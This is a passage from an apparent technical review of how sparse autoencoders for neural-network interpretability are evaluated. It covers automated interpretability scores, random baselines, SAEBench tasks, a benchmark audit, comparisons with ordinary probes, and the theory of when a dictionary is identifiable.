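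Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is slightly too strong. An average of 1 would show that every unit is a true feature, but the code could still miss some true features. For example, a code made up of three copies of the elephant feature also has an average of 1.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because some mixtures are easy to describe. In the absorption example, the parent latent fires for animals other than elephants. Its firing pattern is the animal feature minus the elephant feature, a weighted sum that should score below 1. But "animals other than elephants" is a short and accurate description, and even "animals" would be wrong only on passages about elephants. A latent for "cats or cars" is also easy to describe, though an intrusion test could penalise it. If three passages are about cats, one is about cars and the intruder is about tax law, the judge could plausibly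 pick either the car passage or the tax law passage as the intruder.

Klindt and colleagues themselves identify a problem with treating interpretability as a property of a unit alone. In an intrusion test with the words "apple", "orange" and "android", the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit, but "orange" if the theme is operating systems. How similar two words seem depends on context, which people infer from the other examples, so the same unit's score can change with the examples shown. Klindt and colleagues conclude that scores based on judging similarity in pairs are insufficient and call for measures that take context into account. More examples would help, since adding "banana" makes fruit the obvious theme, but the score would then partly reflect how the researcher chose the examples.

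The second premise fails for any true feature that people don't recognise. Suppose a network uses a chemical regularity that nobody has described, and a latent matches it perfectly. The passages that activate the latent would look unrelated to judges, so it might score 0.2. A latent that mixed the same feature with a familiar one, such as acidity, might score 0.5 because judges would recognise half of its examples. Choosing by score would favour the wrong latent. Dropping the description helps only with patterns that people can see but not name. The test can't distinguish meaningless latents from unfamiliar concepts among the one in seven latents that Paulo and Belrose could hardly interpret.

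Several different dictionaries can each be easy to describe. EleutherAI found that many latents that appear in one training run but not in another are interpretable. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent belongs to a single true set of concepts.

### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

If a high score indicates that an SAE has found concepts a network learned, SAEs trained on an untrained network should score poorly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

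- the normal trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

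They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens at several layers of each version, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active at a time. They took 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and to score the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was AUROC, the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing would score 0.5.

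The trained model and the three random versions had similar scores, all well above the control. This held with different numbers of latents, and when Heap and colleagues repeated some runs with ten times as much training text. The quality of the SAE also had little effect on interpretability scores. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time reconstructed activations much worse, but their interpretability scores were similar. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with randomly frozen parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

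The latents help explain the similarity. One latent from a Pythia model at initialisation fires on the token "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a model with random weights, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, in Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. These latents respond to the token regardless of its meaning, and a judge can easily predict when they fire if the description mentions that token.

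To measure how common this is, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Some of the trained model's latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, including one that responded to phrases about economic development. The random models had few such latents, but the average score did not show this difference.

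Single-token latents can survive random layers because a token has the same embedding each time it appears. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but preserves the code z, so an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers make activations sparser. In a toy experiment, they passed two datasets, one built from sparse features and one of pure noise, through a small random network. The outputs were almost equally easy for SAEs to represent sparsely, although the inputs had differed considerably. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

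Some researchers thought the problem was with the scoring and not with SAEs. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to score, and another expects latents from random networks to be much worse on closer inspection. The discussion quotes an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a randomised version of their own small model. They found many single-token latents, for words such as "span" and "file", but could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, found single-token features concentrated in the first layer, which suggests they are less typical of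 deep layers in trained models.

This reply is a convincing defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones. But anyone who makes it concedes that average interpretability is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The "Stark" latent may be a true feature of the activations, because the token's embedding contributes a direction to them, but it isn't a concept that the network learned or uses.

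### Five criteria for a whole dictionary

Since an average over latents can miss duplicates and absent features, one response is to add requirements for the dictionary as a set. Zhang and Wang propose that an SAE's latents should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units", meaning basic parts to which a person can attribute the network's behaviour without breaking them down further. Ideally, concepts and latents would correspond one to one. They derive four criteria from this ideal and a fifth from the limits of human attention:

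- Non-redundancy: no two latents represent the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity: each latent represents only one concept.
- No dead units: every latent is in use.
- Per-input sparsity: few latents fire at once, so that a person can read the explanation.

The first four depend on the size of the dictionary. If it has too few latents, some concepts must be missing or share a latent. If it has too many, some latents must be dead or duplicate others.

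Zhang and Wang measure completeness by reconstruction error, and redundancy by the cosine similarity of decoder directions, counting a pair as redundant at 0.7 or above. For monosemanticity, they introduce DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), because a plain average counts every latent equally although a few account for much of the activity. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation. If three latents fire with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the strongest has a dominance of 0.6. In the median SAE they examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an average input, even though the dictionaries had thousands of latents.

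DAME ranks latents by average dominance, divides them into quarters and samples 20 from each. A language model sees the 20 strongest passages for a latent and describes it in at most 15 words. A judge then uses the description to rank three new passages by activation, one each with high, medium and low activation. The score is the share of questions where the judge gets the order exactly right, and random guessing would score one in six. Ranking tests whether the description captures differences in activation strength, which yes-or-no predictions don't measure. To check this, Zhang and Wang wrote two descriptions for each of 80 artificial features, a correct one and one that swapped high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores did so for at most 22.

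Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 SAEs. Latents in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and they scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was widest for BatchTopK SAEs, where scores rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, perhaps because the ones tested had an unusually high L0. The overall difference is small, but it persisted when they allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fired equally often, or used different language models.

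Dominant latents also tended to have more near-duplicates. In the median SAE, those in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active latent. Some near-duplicates had similar directions but fired in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one SAE for a small Pythia model, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a sample where the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, they fired together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the network's activations raised the probability of the same chosen token. Descriptions of when they fire would make them look like two separate concepts.

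Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as contributing most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only a latent's share of the SAE's code, and a latent that fires strongly may have little effect on the network's output.

### Truth or tidiness

The five criteria describe a dictionary that is convenient for people to use. We can test whether they also favour a correct one by applying them to the animal and elephant example, where we know the true dictionary.

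| Criterion | True dictionary | Wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy (cosine similarity of the two directions) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Completeness (explained variance) | 1 | 1 |
| Monosemanticity (likely descriptions) | "animals", "elephants" | "animals other than elephants", "elephants" |
| No dead units | both latents fire | both latents fire |
| Per-input sparsity (average active latents) | 0.14 | 0.10 |

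Only non-redundancy favours the true dictionary, and the wrong one narrowly fails that test, with a similarity just above the threshold of 0.7. If the elephant feature fired twice as strongly, the similarity would fall to 0.45 and the wrong dictionary would pass. Sparsity favours the wrong dictionary. DAME would probably not separate the two, because it draws most of its test passages from those in which the latent fires, and the error is in the elephant passages where the animal latent does not fire.

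Testing for non-redundancy can also penalize a correct dictionary. A network might represent two related concepts, such as two breeds of dog, with similar directions, and their latents would then look like duplicates. Zhang and Wang found that latents with more similar directions tend to have more similar descriptions, but that would be true whether the latents were duplicates or represented related concepts.

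Zhang and Wang justify the sparsity criterion by how much a person can take in, not by whether the latents match the network's true concepts. An L0 below the true value makes an SAE easier to read, even though its latents then mix features. Dead latents waste capacity but do not make the other latents wrong. Whether a latent is monosemantic depends on which concepts the researcher has chosen and at what level of detail. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that successfully describing a latent does not prove that it represents only one of those concepts.

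The criteria can also conflict. Across 246 SAEs, those that better preserved the network's predictions tended to have lower automated interpretability scores, with a rank correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among SAEs with 4,096 latents. If both scores measured closeness to the true features, we would expect them to rise together. Zhang and Wang attribute the conflict to small dictionaries, which have to sacrifice either interpretability or accurate predictions. That explanation fits the stronger correlation at 4,096 latents, but it also means that an SAE can score high on interpretability by leaving out whatever is hard to describe.

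The most direct evidence that the dominance result reflects how well latents match true concepts comes from artificial data. Zhang and Wang built activations from 128 known concepts and trained 105 SAEs on them. For each latent, they compared its correlation with the best-matching concept to its correlation with the second best. A small gap indicated that the latent mixed concepts. In 71 of the 105 SAEs, the most dominant latents had significantly smaller gaps than the others. This test needs no descriptions or language-model judge, but it needs a list of the true concepts, which is unavailable for a real network.

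## Task benchmarks and tests of the benchmarks

If latents match a network's concepts, a researcher should be able to use one latent to detect a concept, or switch that latent off to remove the concept and nothing else. Several benchmarks score SAEs on tasks like these.

### The tasks in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built the standard collection of benchmarks, *SAEBench*. They point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent firing at a time and still explain nothing. They doubt that any single score is ideal, so their suite combines measures of reconstruction, automated interpretability and absorption with several tasks.

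Both dictionaries in the animal and elephant example reconstruct perfectly, but only the true one lets us edit one concept at a time, and a task could test for this. Suppose we want to remove "elephant" from the activation f₁ + f₂ and keep "animal". With the true dictionary, setting the elephant latent to zero leaves f₁, the "animal" direction. In the wrong dictionary, the elephant latent carries both directions, so setting it to zero removes "animal" too.

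Sparse probing tests whether a labelled concept, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a few latents. It averages each latent's activation over a text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on only those k. High accuracy at k = 1 would mean that a single latent detects the concept. The animal latent in the wrong dictionary fires on only 60% of animals, so on a test with equal numbers of animals and non-animals it would be 80% accurate, while the true animal latent would be 100% accurate. At k = 2, the wrong dictionary would also reach 100%, because the probe could use the elephant latent too.

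RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tests whether latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. It encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", overwrites some of the latents for Paris with their values for Tokyo, and puts the decoded result back into the network. After a good edit, the network places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". An optimiser uses 7,000 training examples to choose which latents to overwrite. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others. A high score would show that different latents carry country and language, and that later layers respond to them accordingly. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87.

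Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to tell the professions apart. The evaluation zeroes the n latents most relevant to gender and tests the probe on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated:

SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

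"Unbiased accuracy" is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, the unbiased one is right 95% of the time, and zeroing the latents raises the biased probe to 74%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. A high score would show that a few latents contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes, such as five professions, each with its own probe. The evaluation zeroes the latents most relevant to one profession and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the drop in accuracy for the targeted profession minus the average drop for the others. If the attorney probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, TPP is 0.17. A high score would show that each profession has its own latents.

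SCR and TPP set the latents to zero because this is a stricter test than steering, which changes the network's behaviour by setting latents to chosen values. Steering a few latents can work even if a concept is spread over many, but zeroing removes the concept only if it covers all the latents that carry it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that reconstruction predicted the other scores poorly. Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK, but at the usual values of L0 it did best on sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability but worsened SCR for most designs other than Matryoshka. If the task scores are valid, researchers who compare designs by reconstruction alone are overlooking Matryoshka, the best design.

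Heap and colleagues had found that interpretability scores barely distinguished trained networks from untrained ones. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia 1B. Sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher for the trained network, as one would hope, but TPP was higher for the untrained one. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on the untrained network are less accurate. The same caution applies to the sparse probing and SCR results. A probe on the full activations was 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% for the untrained one, so part of the gap in sparse probing reflects what the network represents, regardless of how well the SAE separates it.

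### Baselines with random parts

Comparing SAEs trained on the same network avoids that problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with random parts:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, which largely fixes what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
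- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, one JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved.

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines scored about as well as ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. If the benchmarks measured how well an SAE had learned the network's features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

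These figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did well on everything. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, are less even:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
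| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The raw scores understate the editing gap, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by preserving all the other facts and never changing the target. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so their similar scores provide little evidence about the baselines. The frozen encoder also did poorly on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

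The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they favour the parts of the space where activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell to 0.43 and one-latent probing to 0.67.

The comparisons covered two models and several layers, with three runs of each version. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match the fully trained SAEs, even if some of the gaps are small.

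### How random is the closest baseline?

The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that equals trained SAEs at editing, and there is a geometric reason to doubt that it is really random. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t a target direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

0.8r + 0.6t

also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. It satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with the target is 0.6. That is far above chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given target. The "short" latent affected the model's spelling with a similarity of just 0.12 to the direction for an initial S. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is also free to learn, so its latents can fire on the right inputs even when their directions are only partly right.

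Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a particular feature, and infer that soft-frozen latents are very unlikely to align with features. The calculation rules out latents that start close to a feature, but a latent could still move partway towards one.

The experiments with tighter limits come closest to answering the objection. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 or 0.95 reduces the best possible match with a perpendicular target to 0.44 or 0.31, yet editing scores fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. But 0.31 is still more than three times the best chance match, and editing dropped to 0.56 when the directions could not move at all. A small learned component in each direction therefore seems to account for much of the editing performance. The soft-frozen results are good evidence that an SAE can score well with directions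 far from the true ones, but weak evidence that it can do so without learning.

The objection doesn't apply to the SAE with a frozen decoder, because its directions never move. That SAE came close to the trained one at one-latent probing. But sparse probing uses only the code, and the encoder was trained normally, so the result shows that sparse probing doesn't test whether a latent's direction is right. Even the SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.64, against 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any labelled concept by chance.

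They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and measuring the gap on each score separately. This would at least show how much of a high score an SAE can get without learning its directions or its encoder.

### An audit of the scores

Random baselines indicate how well a bad SAE can do, but researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between reasonable ones. In May 2026, Chanin audited six SAEBench scores for that purpose: the four task scores, automated interpretability, and a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The audit set out five properties that a good score should have:

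- It rises with the SAE's true quality, where that is known.
- It rises over the course of training.
- It stays nearly the same when someone repeats the evaluation with a different random seed.
- It separates different SAEs by clearly more than its own noise.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

Chanin first scored one public Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for RAVEL and the newer probing score, 4.4% for SCR and 39% for TPP. The SCR and TPP figures are for ten zeroed latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. Karvonen and colleagues emphasised 20, where the standard deviation for TPP was still 36% of the mean. With 50 latents zeroed, the SAE's average TPP was 0.094, and two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for a single evaluation of each to reliably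 tell them apart.

Chanin followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. TPP declined in all four when the evaluation zeroed 50 or more latents, and SCR declined in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting. Chanin considers this a clear fault in the metrics, since it implies that SAEs get worse with training. The declines alone don't prove a fault, because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and latents could really become worse at isolating concepts, as happens in absorption. But TPP rose in the same four SAEs when the evaluation zeroed ten latents or fewer, so whether training seems to help depends on how many latents the researcher zeroes.

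A harder test used four slightly different Matryoshka designs, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the designs by more than chance variation: four measures of reconstruction, the newer probing score with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. On SCR and TPP at the standard setting, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs. An improvement reported from one run after a change this small could easily be luck. The scores also disagreed about which SAEs were better. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka designs.

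To test the first property, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, and trained 35 of them on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. The audit included an oracle, an SAE with 4,096 latents whose directions and activations were exactly right. Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and compared them with the matching score. Interpretability can't be tested this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe, and RAVEL can't because there is no language model to edit.

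Sparse probing agreed best with the matching score. With 16 latents, their rank correlation was 0.49 when the task was to detect a single feature and 0.87 when it was to detect a logical combination of features. But sparse probing saturates, since almost every SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, while their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A researcher could use it to reject a poor SAE but not to tell a decent one from a good one.

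At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the matching score (−0.03) and a correlation of −0.69 with F1, which measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with the matching score, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the evaluation zeroed 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one latent per feature, so zeroing a fixed number also removes many unrelated features. In smaller tests on variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

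Chanin also made two damaged versions of a real Gemma SAE. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent had another latent's direction. The other was entirely random but had the same L0.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
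| SCR | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling makes nearly every direction wrong but doesn't change sparse probing or interpretability scores, which depend only on when latents fire. Sparse probing scores can still correlate with the matching score in normally trained SAEs because training ties a latent's direction to when it fires. The random SAE's scores of 0.74 and 0.69 also show that a meaningless dictionary can look good to someone who doesn't know the baseline.

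RAVEL is therefore the only task score in the audit that is both repeatable and sensitive to directions. Nobody has checked it against known features in this way, and the soft-frozen decoder shows that directions can be substantially wrong without lowering the RAVEL score.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

All of these scores compare SAEs with one another or with damaged versions of themselves. A researcher with a practical task also wants to know whether an SAE beats simpler methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 labelled datasets, which later formed the basis of the newer probing score in Chanin's audit. They reasoned that if latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few latents should have an advantage when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable, because it has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

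"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compared probes on up to 128 SAE latents with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the full activations of Gemma 2 9B. The study chose a method for each dataset using separate validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results. This avoided exaggerating the benefit by picking the best of many SAEs by its test results. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They also gave no improvement on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

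In one dataset, the task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It combined each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they tried combining tokens on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too. They attribute much of the apparent advantage to weak baselines. They also compared eight SAE designs published over about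 fourteen months and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

Other groups reached similar conclusions in 2025. Chanin cites a report from Google DeepMind, *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, in which SAEs also failed to beat simpler methods on a safety-relevant probing task. In another benchmark, AxBench, steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it or steering it with the difference between its average activations with and without a concept. The steering result is in dispute, as a Stanford web page, *Methodological disaster zone*, mentions a reply to AxBench whose title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

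### Poor tools and wrong features

Even a perfect dictionary could lose to an ordinary probe, so losing does not show that an SAE has the wrong features. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information than the activation. If a concept is a single feature, an ordinary probe with enough labeled examples can find its direction without an SAE. If the concept isn't a single feature, as seems likely for "this headline appeared on the front page", no latent should match it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a network's true features might give probes only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

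The "living room" latent is a poor tool for anyone working in French, but the network may well have a separate feature for the English phrase. Showing that the latent is wrong would require evidence that the network uses a language-independent feature that the SAE missed.

A wrong dictionary can also be useful. The "elephants" and "animals other than elephants" latents together detect animals perfectly. The frozen decoder's latents were nearly as good as trained ones at one-latent probing, even though their directions had nothing to do with the network's features. Both success and failure at probing are therefore weak evidence about whether the features are true. Editing tasks are more informative in principle, because the wrong animal dictionary can't remove "elephant" alone, but SCR and TPP are too unreliable for this advantage to help.

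Defenders of SAEs can also reply that detecting known concepts was never the main purpose. An ordinary probe needs labels, so someone has to think of the concept first, whereas an SAE might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues see some merit in this. An ordinary classifier finds one broad pattern that separates two classes, while an SAE can break the difference into several independent parts that people can inspect.

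Two discoveries in their own work began with latents. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, of human and AI-written text, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

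Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could have led to the same discovery in both cases. They had also used the datasets' labels to pick out the latents, so neither case shows an SAE finding something without labels. The argument from discovery is still a fair answer to the probe comparisons, because those comparisons don't test discovery. But a latent can suggest a good hypothesis without being a true feature, as long as someone checks the hypothesis by other means. SAEs with frozen parts also had latents with clear themes, such as words for kindness and expressions about future deadlines. A direct test would compare how many previously unlabelled concepts people find, and later confirm, with a trained SAE and with one that has frozen parts.

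## Identifiability: when the data admit only one dictionary

Every score so far evaluates a trained SAE. A more basic question is whether the activations contain enough information to single out one dictionary. If several quite different dictionaries fit the activations equally well, neither more data nor a better SAE will reveal which one is true.

A problem is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one solution. Reordering a dictionary's features doesn't change the activations it reconstructs, and neither does doubling the length of a direction while halving its strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore say that a set of activations has a unique sparse coding if all the ways of writing it with at most k active features per activation differ only in the order and scaling of the features.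 Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use "identifiable" to mean that separately trained SAEs nearly agree, which is easier to measure.

Identifiability in Hillar and Sommer's sense depends on the data and the assumptions, not on any SAE, so a training run can still miss the unique solution. A unique dictionary may also be uninterpretable, since its directions could represent regularities that nobody has words for. A wrong dictionary can still be useful. If we replace two features with their sum and difference, the dictionary is wrong, but a linear probe works as well as before because it can undo the mixing.

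### What sparsity adds

Without sparsity or some other assumption about how the features fire, the dictionary is not identifiable. Write the true features as the columns of a matrix F and their strengths as a list a, so that x = Fa. For any invertible matrix M,

x = (FM⁻¹)(Ma)

The columns of FM⁻¹ form a different dictionary, Ma is its code, and the reconstruction is exactly the same.

Suppose the true features are f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and a rival dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). When the first feature fires alone, the activation is (1, 0). Both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly, but the true code, (1, 0), has one active latent and the rival code, (0.71, 0.71), has two, so sparsity favours the true dictionary. This works only because the features sometimes fire alone. If both fired on every input, the two dictionaries would be equally sparse. Independent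 component analysis, an older method, can single out a dictionary by assuming instead that the features' strengths are statistically independent and not normally distributed.

### What a classifier keeps

An SAE can hope to recover the hidden variables that Klindt and colleagues start from only if the network has kept them in a simple form. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that a classifier does so under these assumptions:

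- Each input comes from a list z of hidden factors, which is a point on a sphere in d dimensions.
- Each class has a centre on the sphere, and its inputs scatter around that centre equally in all directions. There are many classes and their centres are well spread out.
- Two different lists of factors never produce the same input.
- The network has d output dimensions followed by a linear classifier, and training reaches the global minimum of the usual classification loss.

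The conclusion is that the network's output f(x) is a linear function of z. To see why, note that the log-probability of a class is κv·z plus a term that all equally common classes share. Here v is the centre of the class and κ measures how tightly its inputs cluster. The network computes its own score for the class as βw·f(x), where w is a learned vector and β a learned scale. At the minimum, the differences between class scores have to match:

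β(w − w′)·f(x) = κ(v − v′)·z

With enough classes in different directions, these equations can hold only if f(x) is linear in z.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data that met the assumptions, measuring how much of the variation in the true factors a linear map from the network's output could explain. The map explained 99.8% with 5 dimensions, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20, but only 65.5% with 5 dimensions and much tighter clusters. The theorem covers all these cases, so the decline must come from imperfect training or limited data. It could be worse in real networks, which have thousands of dimensions. Results on more realistic data were encouraging. In networks trained only to classify pictures of simple 3D shapes, linear predictions of an object's size had a correlation of 0.99 with the truth, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the raw pixels.

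For SAEs, the most serious limitation is that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors. Klindt and colleagues, who build on the result, acknowledge that superposition violates this assumption. They also note that the theorem assumes factors spread over a sphere, whereas sparse coding needs factors that are mostly zero. The result also concerns the output that feeds the final classifier, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

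Klindt and colleagues tested linearity directly, avoiding some of these assumptions. They gave a vision model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and found that the first two activations added up to roughly the third. Ten further examples showed the same pattern well beyond chance, while adding the images' pixels did not produce it. But even if a network were perfectly linear, its activations would still be an unknown mixture of the factors, as in the example with M, and recovering the factors would take a further assumption, such as sparsity.

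### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we know the true dictionary and only need to work out which features are active. This is the subject of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from fewer measurements than they have entries.

If two codes with at most k active features give the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. The codes are therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Hillar and Sommer call this the spark condition. With three spokes in a plane, any two directions are independent, so codes with one active feature are unique. Codes with up to two active features are not unique, because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃, so (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. Most SAEs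 don't allow negative strengths, which removes this ambiguity because every point in the plane lies either between one pair of neighbouring spokes or on a single spoke.

Checking every set of 2k directions is rarely possible, so researchers look for simpler conditions that guarantee independence. One is low coherence. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. Codes are unique if

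k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

since the overlaps are then too small for any 2k directions to cancel out. The spokes have a coherence of 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

Another is the restricted isometry property (RIP). For directions of length 1, it requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

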